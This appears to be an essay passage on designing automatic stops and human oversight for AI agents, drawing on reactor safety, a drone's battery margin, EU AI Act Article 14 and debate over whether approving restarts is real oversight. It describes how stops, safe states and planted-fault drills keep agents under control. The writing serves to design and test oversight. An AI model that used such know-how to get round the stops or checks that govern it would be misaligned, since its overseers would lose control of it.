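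An automatic stop partway through a chemical step should shut off some equipment and leave the rest running. If a reactor is receiving an ingredient that releases heat as it reacts, the feed should stop but the stirring and cooling should continue. Suppose the full dose would warm the mixture by 300°C without cooling, and a tenth of it has built up unreacted. If the stop also switches off the cooling, that tenth can still warm the mixture by 30°C, which may be enough to start a more dangerous reaction. Engineers often choose feed valves that close when power fails and cooling-water valves that open.

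Restarting the feed needs as much care as stopping it. If the mixture cools during a long pause, the reaction may slow down. Resuming the feed at the old rate would then let the ingredient build up and react all at once when the temperature rises. The operator has to warm the mixture and check that the reaction is running before adding more.

An automatic stop can also interrupt software partway through a task. An agent that moves 10,000 customer records to a new system and stops after 6,000 may leave both systems incomplete. If the agent works in batches of 100, the stop can let it finish or reverse the current batch first. If a batch takes 20 seconds, this can add as much as 20 seconds to S, so it is suitable only if the fault does little harm in that time.

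Some safe states don't last. A delivery drone that hovers while it waits for instructions may have nine minutes of battery left and need two to land. Its operator then has seven minutes to answer before the drone has to land without permission.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. These people must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, detect malfunctions and override its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. For the reactor, such a button would need to cut the feed but leave the cooling running.

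The article sets no maximum response time and does not require a person to approve every action. An automatic stop can therefore help a provider meet the article's aim of preventing or minimising risks. But people still need a way to interrupt the system themselves, including when the automatic trigger misses a fault.

Many agents fall outside these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* classifies an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk, but a finance agent as high-risk only if it assesses creditworthiness. An agent that only pays refunds would normally not be covered.

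The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. A European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight is meant to turn Article 14 into technical requirements. Early in 2026, it was still a working draft, and the EU's AI Office had not yet published specific guidance on agents.

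### Whether restarting counts as oversight

Someone who only decides whether to restart a system can't prevent the harm that triggered the stop. Critics can therefore argue that this person is there mainly to take the blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so. The person is also under pressure to approve a restart, because the losses from the pause are visible and grow every minute, while the harm from a bad restart is only possible. When stops are frequent, reviewers may approve restarts without reading the cases or pass the cases to another AI, as Pistillo and colleagues describe for other kinds of review.

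Defenders of automatic stops can reply that nobody could have stepped in during the first seconds, so demanding it would only produce a pretence of control. A person deciding whether to restart the system has time to think, and also has evidence of what the system did, which a reviewer of plans doesn't have. In the framework by Gaube and colleagues, oversight includes both real-time intervention and work over days or weeks to redesign or retrain a system so that it does not cause the same harm again. This supports a broader view, in which the people who choose the trigger and the safe state are exercising oversight before anything goes wrong.

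The defenders have the better argument when the person has real choices. An employee who can keep the refund agent switched off, lower its threshold or send it back to the developers controls what it does next. If the employee can only press "resume", or a manager counts every minute of downtime against them, a timer could restart the agent just as well.

Planted faults can test reviewers of plans, and they can also test whether staff refuse a restart while the fault is still present. Some of the drills should be false alarms, because otherwise staff who refuse every restart would pass.
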